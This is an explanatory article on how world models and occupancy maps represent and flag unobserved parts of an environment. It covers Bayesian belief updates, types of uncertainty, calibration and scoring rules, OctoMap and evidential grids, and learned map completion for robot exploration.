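# How learned world models represent and flag the parts of an environment they have not observed

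## Observed, inferred and unknown: the basic ideas

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a learned model that represents the state of an environment and predicts what an agent will observe there, often as a result of the agent's own actions. The agent may be a household robot, a self-driving car or a player in a video game. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry "working models" of the physical world in their minds and use them to try out actions before taking them. In *World Models* (2026), Zidan, Pan and colleagues trace the engineering version of this idea to a control system by Jürgen Schmidhuber in which one module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions.

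Most current designs share a few parts. An encoder compresses camera images or other sensor data into a compact state. A dynamics model takes that state and a proposed action and predicts the next state. Some systems add a decoder, which turns a state back into an image so that people can inspect the prediction. By chaining such predictions an agent can compare several plans without moving. In the notation of Zidan and colleagues, the model approximates

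p(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t | s_t, a_t),

the probability of the next state s, the next observation o and the reward r, given the present state and the action a. The whole expression depends on s_t, the present state. In chess the board shows it completely. In a building no sensor does, so the model has to infer the present state from the history of what the agent has seen and done.

A robot's sensors miss things for ordinary reasons. A door or cupboard may block the line of sight (occlusion), an object may be behind the robot and outside the camera's field of view, or the robot may not yet have gone down a corridor. An observation can also go out of date, as when somebody moves the chairs in a room the robot saw twenty minutes ago. Strictly, an unobserved region is a part of the environment that no sensor reading has yet covered, so that room does not qualify, although its present arrangement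 is also hidden from the robot. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) adds a subtler case from robot manipulation, in which a gripper touches an unseen object and may change its position.

Adding cameras reduces the unobserved part of an environment but does not eliminate it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, lists "locality" among the basic properties of any world model, meaning that an agent with finite resources perceives only a local region, while everything outside that region continues to influence it. For example, a car about to come around a corner matters before any sensor detects it.

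A world model therefore has to supply content, called a completion, for places it has no readings from. Zidan and colleagues report that Yann LeCun gives world models two tasks, inferring missing information about the current state of the world and predicting plausible future states. Completion is the first task and is not in itself an error. "Hallucination" here means output that looks plausible but contradicts the observations or the real environment. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes clear instances in video generators, such as objects that appear, vanish or deform in ways physics forbids. A model that fills the far side of a kitchen with a plausible fridge has not hallucinated merely because it inferred the fridge. Whether the fridge is there and whether the model marks it as a guess are separate questions.

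### Prior, posterior and belief

In a robotics exercise from the University of Chicago's *Class Meeting 03*, a robot faces a door that is either open or closed. Before looking, the robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to each state. This is the prior. The robot's unreliable camera reports "open" 60% of the time when the door is open and 20% of the time when it is closed. When the camera reports "open", the robot multiplies each prior by the probability of that report, which gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for open and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for closed. It then rescales the two numbers so that they sum to one. The result, 0.75 for open and 0.25 for closed, is the posterior.

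In the exercise, the robot next pushes the door, and a push opens a closed door 80% of the time. This raises the probability of "open" to 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.95 before the camera takes another picture. A second "open" report raises it to about 0.98. The update therefore has a prediction step, which estimates the action's effect without a new sensor reading, and a correction step, which adjusts that estimate using a reading. Only the prediction step applies directly to a region out of sight, and a world model is a learned version of that step.

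The running result of all these updates is the belief, a probability distribution over possible states of the environment:

b(s) = P(s | observations).

The belief is also conditioned on the agent's past actions and its initial distribution over states, as the fuller formula in *A Model Approximation Scheme for Planning in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* shows. The standard framework for acting on such a belief is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

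An agent keeps a whole distribution over states, not just the most probable state, because its uncertainty can affect what it should do next. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the example of a robot in an office building that is almost certain it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. If the robot keeps only the more likely floor, it loses the information that it is unsure which floor it is on and should go and read a sign to find out.

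Their second example shows how much an agent can learn from not seeing its goal. Four squares lie in a row. The third from the west is the goal, and the other three look identical. A robot's step goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise, but the robot stays where it is if a wall at either end blocks it. It starts with a probability of one third on each of the three plain squares. After it steps east and does not see the goal, its belief, from west to east, is 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After it steps east again and still does not see the goal, the belief is 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74, with most of the probability now on the easternmost square.

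Now the door is half open. Through the gap, the robot sees a strip of floor and the back of a chair, but the door hides the rest of the room, where there may be a table. In this invented example, half of all such rooms have a table behind the door. A chair is visible through the gap in 60% of the rooms with a table and 15% of the rooms without one. The same arithmetic as before gives 0.30 for a table and 0.075 for no table, so the posterior probability of a table is 0.8. The robot has not detected a table with any sensor. It infers the 0.8 from the chair it sees and from how often chairs and tables occur together.

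In a textbook problem, an engineer writes such regularities down. Kaelbling and colleagues state that their planning method takes as given "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics". A learned world model has no guarantee of being complete or correct. Its network learns the 0.5, the 0.6 and the 0.15, or something that serves the same purpose, from its training data, usually without storing them as separate numbers. Together they form the learned prior. If these regularities hold in other buildings but not in this one, the answer can be poor even when the Bayesian arithmetic is correct.

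Researchers also use the word "belief" more loosely for learned systems. In *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, the belief is a single vector, which the network revises after each action and observation. A further step computes a bell-shaped distribution over hidden states from the vector. Reading a probability such as 0.8 for "table" from the vector requires additional components.

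### Two sources of doubt

The 0.8 leaves one chance in five that there is no table, and that doubt can arise in two ways.

Suppose the model trained on a million homes, and 80% of those that offered this view had a table behind the door. Training on another million would not change that percentage, because the view is compatible with rooms with or without a table there. This is aleatoric uncertainty ("relating to chance"), which more training data cannot remove because the observations allow several outcomes.

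Suppose instead that the model trained on only ten such homes, eight of them with a table. Its estimate of 0.8 is now unreliable because the true rate might be 0.6 or 0.95, and data from more homes would settle the question. This is epistemic uncertainty ("relating to knowledge"), which comes from a lack of relevant training data.

A robot at a doorway can remove its aleatoric uncertainty about a room by stepping forward to see all of it, with no extra training. Textbooks often describe aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible and epistemic uncertainty as reducible, which therefore fits robots badly. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating both kinds in classifiers, acknowledges that aleatoric uncertainty falls when additional features are measured. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) makes the same observation about chatbots that can ask a follow-up question. It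 also cites an older engineering argument by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen that the two labels merely record which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce. That may go too far here, because the distinction still helps an engineer choose between another observation, for aleatoric uncertainty, and more training data, for epistemic uncertainty.

Measuring the two separately is harder than defining them. A popular recipe trains several copies of a model, an ensemble, and splits the total uncertainty of their averaged prediction into two terms:

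total entropy = average entropy of the members + disagreement among the members.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For a yes-or-no question, it runs from 0 bits at certainty to 1 bit at fifty-fifty. Researchers usually read the first term as aleatoric and the second as epistemic. If five members each assign 0.8 to the table, the average is 0.8 and the total entropy is 0.72 bits, all of it in the first term. If four members assign 1 and the fifth assigns 0, the average and total entropy are the same, but all of the entropy comes from disagreement and is in the second term, so a user who receives only the average cannot tell the two ensembles apart.

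Specialists disagree about what the second ensemble shows. Kirchhof and colleagues describe a nearly identical case, in which a learner is left with two opposite hypotheses. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement call it maximal here, while those who define it by the number of hypotheses that remain call it close to zero, because the learner has ruled out all but two. A third group defines it by distance from the training data, so their answer depends on whether the model has seen similar inputs before.

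Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also difficult to estimate. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and co-workers in which the aleatoric and epistemic scores had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so the two carried nearly the same information. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) also argues on theoretical grounds that the disagreement term only estimates how much uncertainty further data would remove, and that this estimate can be far off. The concepts are still useful, but a score labelled "epistemic" deserves some suspicion until someone has tested what it predicts.

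### Calibration, and how to score a probability

Whether 0.8 was a good answer can only be tested over many doors, because at any one door 0.8 is compatible with the table being there or not. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that claims made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, gives the example of a weather forecast where it snows on 90% of the days that were given a 90% chance of snow.

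The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap in each group between the average stated confidence and the share of correct predictions, and averages these gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|,

where n_g is the number of predictions in group g and N the total. If a model makes 100 claims at 0.8, of which 80 are right, and 100 claims at 0.6, of which 50 are right, the gaps are 0 and 0.1 and the ECE is 0.05.

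A model can have a low ECE without distinguishing likely cases from less likely ones. Suppose half the homes in a test have a dining room behind the door, always with a table, and the other half have a study, with a table 60% of the time. A model that gives a 0.8 probability of a table at every door has an ECE of zero, because 80% of the rooms have one, even though its predictions don't distinguish dining rooms from studies.

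A scoring rule catches this. It assigns each forecast a penalty once the outcome is known. Two rules dominate. With q for the stated probability and y for the outcome (1 if the table is there, 0 if not),

Brier score = (q − y)²

log loss = −log q if y = 1, and −log(1 − q) if y = 0.

On the dining rooms and studies, the model that always outputs 0.8 has an expected Brier score of 0.16. A model that outputs 1 for dining rooms and 0.6 for studies has an expected score of 0.12. The Brier score distinguishes the two models, although both have zero ECE.

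Both rules are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster minimises the expected penalty only by stating the distribution that the outcome actually follows (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, use the same idea with the opposite sign, so that higher scores are better. Glenn Brier's motive in 1950 was to find a rule that forecasters could not exploit by misstating their beliefs.

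For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Let p be the true probability of a table. The forecaster who states q expects to pay

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not depend on q, so the forecaster cannot change it. The first is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so stating a probability above or below p raises the expected loss by the square of the difference. For log loss, setting the derivative with respect to q to zero also gives q = p.

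Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. One is the absolute distance |q − y|. When p = 0.8, reporting q = 0.8 gives an average penalty of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, while reporting q = 1 gives only 0.2. A network trained on this penalty would therefore learn to overstate its certainty. Because training minimises the penalty, the choice of rule determines whether a model is trained towards informative probabilities.

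Although both rules are strictly proper, they penalize errors differently. The Brier score is never worse than 1, but log loss has no upper limit, so a model that assigns probability zero to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Which of two imperfect world models scores better may therefore depend on the rule.

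### From homes to warehouses

Return to the half-open door and the answer "table, 0.8". The model learned from homes, and in homes where it gives this answer the table is there 80% of the time. Its expected Brier score is

0.8 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.032 + 0.128 = 0.16.

No forecaster with the same view could do better on average. The calibration error is zero.

Now somebody puts the robot to work in warehouses. Doors there stand half open too, and sometimes the back of a chair shows in the gap, but what stands behind the door is mostly pallets. There is a table in 10% of cases. The model receives the same strip of floor and the same chair, and outputs 0.8. Its expected score is

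0.1 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.9 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.004 + 0.576 = 0.58.

Always predicting 0.5 would give a Brier score of 0.25 in the warehouses, while predicting the correct probability, 0.1, would give 0.09. The model's log loss (using natural logarithms) rises from 0.50 in the homes to 1.47 in the warehouses, and its calibration error rises from 0 to 0.7.

A difference like this between the environments a model trained on and those in which people use it is called a distribution shift. This one is hard to notice because the number 0.8 doesn't reveal it. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* defines a model's uncertainty as the loss that would be expected if the model's probabilities were correct. Under squared error, that is the variance, here 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The model's uncertainty is therefore 0.16 at the warehouse door, just as it was at home. The additional 0.42 of expected loss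 at the warehouse can be detected only by opening the door and checking.

Better uncertainty estimates could sometimes have given a warning. In experiments by Mucsányi and co-workers, classifiers tended to give flatter, less confident outputs on unfamiliar inputs, and even scores meant to measure aleatoric uncertainty helped detect those inputs. A real warehouse would probably also look different through the gap, with harsher light and a concrete floor, and a network might respond to that. But Valdenegro-Toro and Mori, quoted by Kirchhof and colleagues, found aleatoric estimates unreliable outside the training distribution, especially in regression, where the models output constant variances. An ensemble doesn't guarantee a warning either, because if all five members trained on the same homes, they may all output 0.8 in the warehouse, making the disagreement term zero.

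Recalibration alone does not solve the problem. An engineer who tested the model in equal numbers of homes and warehouses would find that its 0.8 predictions were right 45% of the time, and might lower the output to 0.45. The model would then be calibrated on the mixed test set but miscalibrated in homes and in warehouses. Calibration depends on both the model and the mix of places it is tested in, so a claim that a world model "is calibrated" is incomplete unless it names those places. The data may also leave out the places that matter most. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* warns that rare faults and safety-critical failures may never appear in a fixed training dataset.

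### Three questions about any hidden region

For each piece of content in a world model's picture of its surroundings, a user needs to ask:

- **Provenance:** did a sensor observe this part, or did the model infer it?
- **Uncertainty:** how likely is it to be right?
- **Coverage:** does the training data support that estimate in this place?

It is tempting to treat these as one question about trust. They come apart in every direction.

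Some systems track provenance by storing measured and imagined states separately. *PileBelief* (2026), which models terrain that a machine's actions reshape, compares candidate actions by copying the current state, applying the predicted changes to the copy and storing the results in an imagined history. Only the action that the machine executes may add to the measured state. Without a rule of this kind, a system can treat a guess from one step as a fact at the next. But labelling something "observed" or "imagined" does not establish whether it is accurate. The camera's report that the door was open was an observation, yet it justified a probability of only 0.75. A table the robot observed this morning may be gone by now. The floor behind the door is almost certainly there, although no sensor has covered it.

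A probability alone is not enough to tell whether the model observed something or inferred it. The robot might assign 0.8 to the table because it glimpsed a table leg in poor light, or because it saw a chair and has learned that chairs are often near tables. A planner that uses only the number will treat these cases alike, though they fail for different reasons and call for different checks. The warehouse example shows that uncertainty also differs from coverage, since the same 0.8 was exactly right in one kind of building and badly wrong in the other, while the label "inferred" was correct in both.

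Good coverage in the training data does not guarantee a confident answer. A model trained on every home in the country may still be unable to tell from the doorway whether the table behind the door is set for dinner. It should then output a probability near the base rate, which the training data supports very well, and the robot can improve on that estimate only by going in to look.

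## Occupancy grids: maps that can say "not yet seen"

An occupancy grid divides a robot's surroundings into small cells and stores the probability that each cell is filled by something solid. Engineers write its update rules by hand, so it is not a learned world model. It is a useful baseline for learned models because it records which cells the sensors have observed and adds no content to the others.

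Occupancy grids began as a way to cope with a poor sensor. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Occupancy Grids in 1984*, the university's Mobile Robot Lab was using a cheap sonar rangefinder from the autofocus of Polaroid cameras. An echo gave an obstacle's distance but not its position within the 30° beam. The lab stopped trying to pinpoint objects and instead accumulated evidence about whether each location was occupied or empty. Elfes (1989), in *Using Occupancy Grids for Mobile Robot Perception and Navigation*, contrasts this with earlier systems that immediately fitted lines and surfaces to the sensor data and relied heavily on assumptions about the building.

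### One beam, cell by cell

Hornung, Wurm and colleagues (2013), in *OctoMap*, present a widely used 3D version, an open-source library whose cells are cubes called voxels. Every voxel has a prior probability of 0.5. The library stores this probability p as log-odds:

L = log(p / (1 − p)).

A probability of 0.5 corresponds to L = 0, and positive values mean that the voxel is more likely full than empty. Log-odds are convenient because Bayes' rule multiplies odds. In the previous section's door example, the camera's report turned odds of 1:1 into 3:1. With logarithms the multiplication becomes an addition, so each sensor reading just adds a fixed number:

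L_new = L_old + l_reading.

Hornung and colleagues add 0.85 to a voxel's log-odds of being occupied when a laser beam ends in it (a hit) and subtract 0.40 when a beam passes through it (a miss). Starting from a probability of 0.5, one hit raises it to 0.70 and one miss lowers it to 0.40.

Suppose a laser points along a row of six cells and its beam reflects off something in the fourth.

1. The software traces a straight line from the sensor to the point of reflection and lists the cells on it.
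2. Cells 1 to 3 each receive −0.40, because the beam could not have crossed them if they were full. Their probability falls from 0.50 to 0.40.
3. Cell 4 receives +0.85 and rises to 0.70.
4. Cells 5 and 6 lie behind the obstacle. They receive nothing and stay at 0.50.

A second identical beam lowers cells 1 to 3 to 0.31 and raises cell 4 to 0.85. Cells 5 and 6 stay at 0.50 no matter how many beams end in cell 4. Elfes derives a profile of the same shape for a perfect sensor, with a probability of 0 in front of the obstacle, 1 at the obstacle and 0.5 behind it.

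OctoMap also limits how strongly repeated readings can mark a voxel as occupied or free. It keeps L between −2 and 3.5, which correspond to probabilities of 0.12 and 0.97, and five agreeing readings bring a new voxel to either limit. If 100 beams hit a voxel and somebody then removes the obstacle, it takes nine misses for the map to show the voxel as probably free. Without the upper limit, L would have reached 85, and it would take 213 misses.

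### When conflict looks like ignorance

Now suppose one beam ends in a cell and two later beams pass through it. The cell's log-odds are 0.85 − 0.40 − 0.40 = 0.05, a probability of 0.51. Cell 6, which no beam has reached, is at 0.50. The two probabilities are almost the same, although one cell has three conflicting readings and the other has none.

Such disagreement is common, for example when a person walks through a scan or a door closes between two scans. Hornung and colleagues describe another cause. When a laser sweeps over a flat surface at a shallow angle, one beam ends in a voxel and the next passes through the same voxel on its way to a farther point, which can leave holes in the mapped surface. They therefore treat a whole sweep as one measurement, in which a hit overrides any misses in the same voxel. This cannot help with the person or the door, because both readings were correct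 when the sensor took them.

A robot should respond differently to the two cells. Three conflicting readings may mean that something moves there, so it makes sense to wait or look again from the same place. A cell without readings requires a new viewpoint. But the robot cannot distinguish these cases from the probability alone. Elfes labels a cell occupied if its probability is above 0.5, empty if it is below and unknown if it is exactly 0.5. This rule would label the conflicting cell occupied because its probability is just 0.05 above the threshold. He also suggests an "unknown band" around the middle. A band from 0.45 to 0.55 would label both cells "unknown", even though a beam has reached one of them.

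OctoMap solves the problem by keeping a record, separate from the probability, of whether a cell has been observed. It stores the map as an octree, a tree in which each cube can split into eight smaller cubes, and creates a node only where a beam has ended or passed through. The conflicting cell has a node with the value 0.05. Cell 6 has no node, so OctoMap treats it as "unknown".

A missing node can be read as unseen space only because the tree stores free space explicitly. If the tree stored only obstacles, a missing node could mean either empty or unseen space. Point clouds have this ambiguity because they list only the places where beams ended. Storing free space takes memory, but the tree can merge eight neighbouring cubes with the same value into one, and unseen space takes no memory. For an outdoor map of the Freiburg campus at 20 cm resolution, the merged tree needed 130 MB, compared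 with 649 MB for a full grid.

The most compact file format also preserves the distinction, using two bits to mark each cube as unknown, occupied, free or subdivided. But it discards the probabilities, so it would save the conflicting cell as "occupied".

A node shows that at least one reading reached a cell, but not how many did or when. Both are simple to add. A grid can store a count of readings next to each log-odds value. Hornung and colleagues report that a collision-avoidance package for robot arms added a time stamp to every node so that it could gradually clear old entries. Clearing old entries addresses the problem in the previous section, where somebody moved the chairs after the robot had looked.

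### Separate masses for free, occupied and unknown

Evidential grids use Dempster–Shafer theory, a generalisation of Bayesian probability that can assign evidence to "occupied or free" without dividing it between the two. Each cell stores three numbers, called masses, that add up to one. They represent the evidence for occupied, the evidence for free, and ignorance, which is the mass assigned to "occupied or free". An unseen cell has all its mass on ignorance.

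*Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule* (Berlenko and Krinkin, 2026) gives a way to convert the example's probabilities into the masses used by Dempster's rule. A hit that would raise an unseen cell's probability of being occupied to 0.7 puts a mass of 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4 on occupied and leaves 0.6 on ignorance. A miss that would lower that probability to 0.4 puts 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2 on free and leaves 0.8 on ignorance.

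To combine two readings, Dempster's rule multiplies each mass of one by each mass of the other. Two misses leave 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 on ignorance and 0.36 on free. Adding the hit gives

occupied: 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.256

free: 0.6 × 0.36 = 0.216

ignorance: 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.384

conflict: 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.144.

The conflict, 0.144, is the product of the mass one source puts on "occupied" and the mass the other puts on "free", which cannot both be true. Dempster's rule drops it and divides the remaining three masses by 1 − 0.144 so that they add up to one. The cell ends with 0.30 on occupied, 0.25 on free and 0.45 on ignorance. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two states gives a single probability of 0.52, which is as uninformative as the 0.51 from log-odds. But the three masses are still far from those of an unseen cell, which are 0, 0 and 1.

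| Readings | Log-odds | Probability | Occupied | Free | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One hit | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 |
| One hit, two misses | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| The same three readings, four times over | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.08 |

Berlenko and Krinkin prove that every informative reading reduces the ignorance mass, whether or not the readings agree. In the last row, the ignorance mass is nearly zero, and the substantial mass on both "occupied" and "free" shows that the readings conflict.

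These grids therefore don't store conflict as a fourth mass, although a system can keep it separately. Berlenko and Krinkin cite work by Moras and co-workers that used high conflict to detect moving obstacles in traffic. The combination rule determines what happens to the conflict. *Deep Inverse Sensor Models as Priors for evidential Occupancy Mapping* (2020) considers Yager's rule alongside Dempster's. Yager's rule adds the conflict to ignorance. In the example, this would raise ignorance from 0.384 to 0.528, moving a cell with contradictory readings back towards "never seen". That seems a poor choice for a robot that needs to distinguish such cells from ones it has never seen.

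Evidential grids are common in driving research. *Reducing Uncertainty by Fusing Dynamic Occupancy Grid Maps* (2020) uses them to combine evidence from several vehicles and to distinguish uncertain cells from unknown ones. *Accurate Training Data for Occupancy Map Prediction in Automated Driving* (2024) builds evidential maps as training data for learned models, with the sensor's false positive and false negative rates as parameters.

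It is less clear that the extra numbers make a better map. Berlenko and Krinkin argue that earlier comparisons used sensor settings that were not equivalent for the two kinds of grid. In their own multi-robot experiment, this mismatch was enough to swing a measure of boundary sharpness from 12% in favour of evidential grids to 22% in favour of log-odds. Once they matched the settings so that a single reading produced the same probability in both, log-odds did slightly better, by 0.001 to 0.022 on scales from 0 to 1, and path planning worked equally well with either. A different way of matching reversed the order on boundary sharpness and Brier score. But all these measures use the single probability, so they don't test whether a robot does better when it can tell conflict from ignorance, which is the main reason to store the masses.

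### What a planner does with unknown cells

A route planner needs a rule for the cells that no beam has reached. It can treat them as free, which gives short routes and lets the robot head for places it has never seen, but the route may run through a wall. The robot would then have to notice the wall in time and turn back, so it must drive slowly enough to stop within the space it has already observed. A planner can also end up with this rule by accident. If the software counts a cell as occupied when its occupancy probability is above a threshold such as 0.6, and as free otherwise, every unseen cell at 0.5 is treated as free.

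Hornung and colleagues argue instead that a robot can plan collision-free paths only through space that its sensors have observed to be free. Treating unknown cells as blocked is safer, but the robot then cannot plan a path to any goal in unseen space. One unseen voxel behind a table leg can block a passage that is wide enough for the robot.

Elfes's navigation system, Dolphin, searched for a path that minimised a cost combining the distance to the goal with the occupancy probabilities of the cells along the way. An unseen cell therefore added more to the cost than a free one and less than a wall. This avoids having to class unseen cells as either free or blocked, but it treats their occupancy probability of 0.5 as a real estimate of risk. It also gives an unseen cell almost the same cost as one with conflicting readings.

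Frontier exploration uses the unknown cells to decide where to look next. A frontier cell is an observed free cell that borders an unknown one, and connected frontier cells form a region that the robot can drive to. The simplest planner sends the robot to the nearest region, updates the map and repeats. Because the robot travels only through observed free space, it can follow the safe rule and still reach new places.

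The cost is extra travel. Aladum and Ahmed (2026), in *MAPLE*, write the choice of frontier as a ratio to maximise:

score = unknown cells the robot expects to see from the frontier / length of the path to it.

Going to the nearest frontier treats every frontier as if it would reveal the same amount, so a doorway into a hall ranks no higher than one into a cupboard at the same distance.

Aladum and Ahmed's method estimates the numerator by drawing 16 plausible completions of the map, each of which extends the observed walls and divides the remaining space into rectangular rooms. It follows hand-written rules and needs no training, unlike the learned predictors in the next section. They tested it in simulation on ten floor plans and ten maps from real buildings, with sensor ranges of 5, 10 and 20 m. It needed 4% to 23% less travel than nearest-frontier exploration to see 90% of the space,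 depending on the set of maps and the sensor range. When they compared single decisions on the same partial maps, the nearest frontier scored on average 28.5% below the best available frontier, while the one their method chose scored 14.5% below it.

So an exploring robot travels somewhat farther with a map that infers nothing, but not much farther. The simulations assumed perfect localisation and noise-free sensors, and the gain from completing the map depends on the building. In one building that departs from right-angled rooms, the completions led to 8% more travel than the nearest-frontier rule at 5 m and 5% more at 10 m. A wrong completion can only add distance in this setting, because the robot's path still runs through observed free space.

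### Exact provenance, no inference

In OctoMap, checking whether a node exists answers the provenance question from the previous section. The answer is only as reliable as the robot's estimate of its own position, since a beam traced from the wrong place updates the wrong cells. Elfes handles this by blurring the map according to how uncertain the position is. In one version, the robot blurs older parts of the map as it moves, so its immediate surroundings stay sharp while distant observations fade, along with the boundary between seen and unseen areas. Glass also causes problems. Hornung and colleagues cut the laser's range to 10 m in a corridor because some beams had gone out through the windows.

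The maps are good where the sensors have looked. Hornung and colleagues built maps from four fifths of the scans and checked them against the remaining fifth, and between 95.8% and 98.5% of the cells matched. This test covers only cells along the scan beams, so it doesn't measure how well the maps represent the space behind the walls.

An occupancy grid needs no training data, although people still have to choose its settings. Hornung and colleagues found theirs by experiment, for laser scanners in mostly static places. The grid represents unseen space the same way even in a new kind of building. In the doorway example, a constant forecast of 0.5 does worse than the learned model in homes but much better in warehouses.

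As a forecast of whether an unseen cell is occupied, though, 0.5 is usually wrong. Hornung and colleagues' map of the Freiburg campus has about 1.1 million occupied and 3.4 million free leaf nodes, so about a quarter are occupied. The share may well differ among unseen cells, because many lie inside walls or underground, but there is no reason to expect it to be exactly half. It is safer to treat 0.5 as a placeholder for "no reading", which is what a missing node means in OctoMap.

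Treating each cell as independent of its neighbours causes a more serious loss. Suppose a robot has seen a straight wall except for ten cells hidden by a cabinet. A person would expect the wall to continue. But if each hidden cell has an independent 0.5 probability of being occupied, the probability of an unbroken wall is 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, the same as for alternating occupied and empty cells. For the same reason, seeing a chair can never raise the probability of a table behind the door. Elfes notes that models with dependent cells are possible, but uses independent cells because they need less computation.

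He prefers to make up for missing information by sensing from more viewpoints, not by making stronger assumptions about the environment. That works well as long as the robot can keep looking. In simulated flights in *Acting from Belief, Looking When Needed* (Yang, Long and colleagues, 2026), a drone using an occupancy map succeeded in 96% and 97% of trials in two types of scene when it looked at every step, but in only 68% and 19% when it looked on demand.

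## Predicting the floor plan beyond the camera's view

A person standing in a hallway can guess that the wall on the right continues out of sight and that the gap on the left leads to another room. An occupancy grid contains no such guesses. In *Occupancy Anticipation for Efficient Exploration and Navigation*, Ramakrishnan, Al-Halah and Grauman (2020) trained a network to add them by predicting a single completed map with one probability per cell. This form of output is still in use. Yu, Zhao and Xu (2026), in *Planning-Oriented 3D Scene Completion via Coupled TUDF-Occupancy Representation Learning from Partial Observations*, predict the same kind of map in 3D and convert it to a filled-or-free map for the path planner.

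### From one image to a larger map

Occupancy Anticipation takes one image from a camera that records colour and depth over a 90° field of view. It projects the depth readings within about 3 m onto a floor plan and uses the height of the points to label cells occupied, free or unknown. A U-Net, a network that compresses an image in several steps and then expands it again, combines this map of what the camera saw with features from the colour image. The network then predicts a map of a fixed square in front of the camera, including cells behind a table, around a corner or outside the field of view.

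For each cell, the network outputs the probability that the cell is occupied and the probability that it is "explored". Ramakrishnan and colleagues call a cell explored if its state, occupied or free, is known.

Training requires the correct values for hidden cells, which the researchers took from 3D scans of real buildings. A simulator can use these scans to produce both the camera's view and the true layout. The simulator does not distinguish obstacles from the void outside the scan, so they kept only an area they grew outward from the visible cells in two rounds. Training minimises the log loss of both probabilities in every cell. When several layouts fit a view, the loss is therefore lowest when the network outputs how often each cell is occupied among them.

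The training target marks the hidden cells in this area as explored, so the network learns to output "explored" for cells that no depth reading has reached. Unlike a node in OctoMap, the label therefore doesn't record whether the cell's value came from a sensor reading.

As the robot moves, the software aligns each new prediction with a global map and averages it in:

new value = 0.9 × old value + 0.1 × prediction.

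If the map holds 0.2 for a cell and every new frame predicts 0.9, the value passes 0.5 after six frames. Active Neural SLAM, the exploration system that Ramakrishnan and colleagues built on, kept the highest value so far, so one false obstacle would stay in the map permanently. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also discard high-entropy predictions before averaging, because these tend to be for places that are hard to anticipate or allow several solutions.

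The entropy filter is a crude test of uncertainty because it lets confident guesses through. The global map stores these guesses in the same two channels as measurements, and a guess can even replace a measurement. In some of the failures that Ramakrishnan and colleagues show, the map marks obstacles in already explored areas as free space.

### Rewarding correct guesses

The robot learned where to explore by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Earlier systems rewarded the area that the robot saw. Ramakrishnan and colleagues rewarded the increase in correct map entries:

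reward at step t = correct entries at t − correct entries at t − 1.

The robot earns reward for a correct map entry whether it saw the place or inferred it. If the network correctly predicts free floor behind a table, the robot earns the reward without looking there, so it learns to spend less time around tables. This saves time as long as tables in a new building resemble those in training. Where they don't, the robot has learned to skip the look that would reveal a wrong prediction. Computing the reward requires the true map, so the reward is available only during training and cannot correct the habit later.

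In the larger test buildings, with noisy motion and 500 actions, a depth-only version of the system mapped 50.3 m² correctly, compared with 44.2 m² for the same design without the reward for correct completions and 39.4 m² for a system that mapped only what it saw. With exact motion, the reward did not help (53.1 m² with it, 54.1 m² without). Ramakrishnan and colleagues attribute the gain under noise to better position estimates. Misaligned frames produce few correct map entries, so the reward also trains the robot to keep track of where it is. The results therefore support completing the map more strongly than they support rewarding correct completions.

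### Map accuracy and navigation

Ramakrishnan and colleagues also scored single predictions on 1,034 views from buildings outside the training set. They used intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over free and occupied space. In the navigation test, the robot knew the target's coordinates and had up to 1,000 actions to stop within 0.2 m of the target. Under the path-weighted score (SPL), a success earns full credit only if the robot took the shortest route.

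| Map available to the robot | Mean IoU | Success | SPL | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible area only, from depth | 19.3% | 86.6% | 76.8% | 226 |
| View extrapolation | 21.0% | 33.3% | 10.4% | 836 |
| Occupancy Anticipation, colour and depth | 56.5% | 93.0% | 80.0% | 172 |
| True map in place of the prediction | 100% | 96.0% | 89.5% | 125 |

Much of the rise in IoU is expected, because the test counts hidden cells, which the visible-area map leaves blank. The gain in navigation is smaller but still useful, with about a quarter fewer actions. Colour barely improved the accuracy of single maps, where a depth-only network reached 56.1%.

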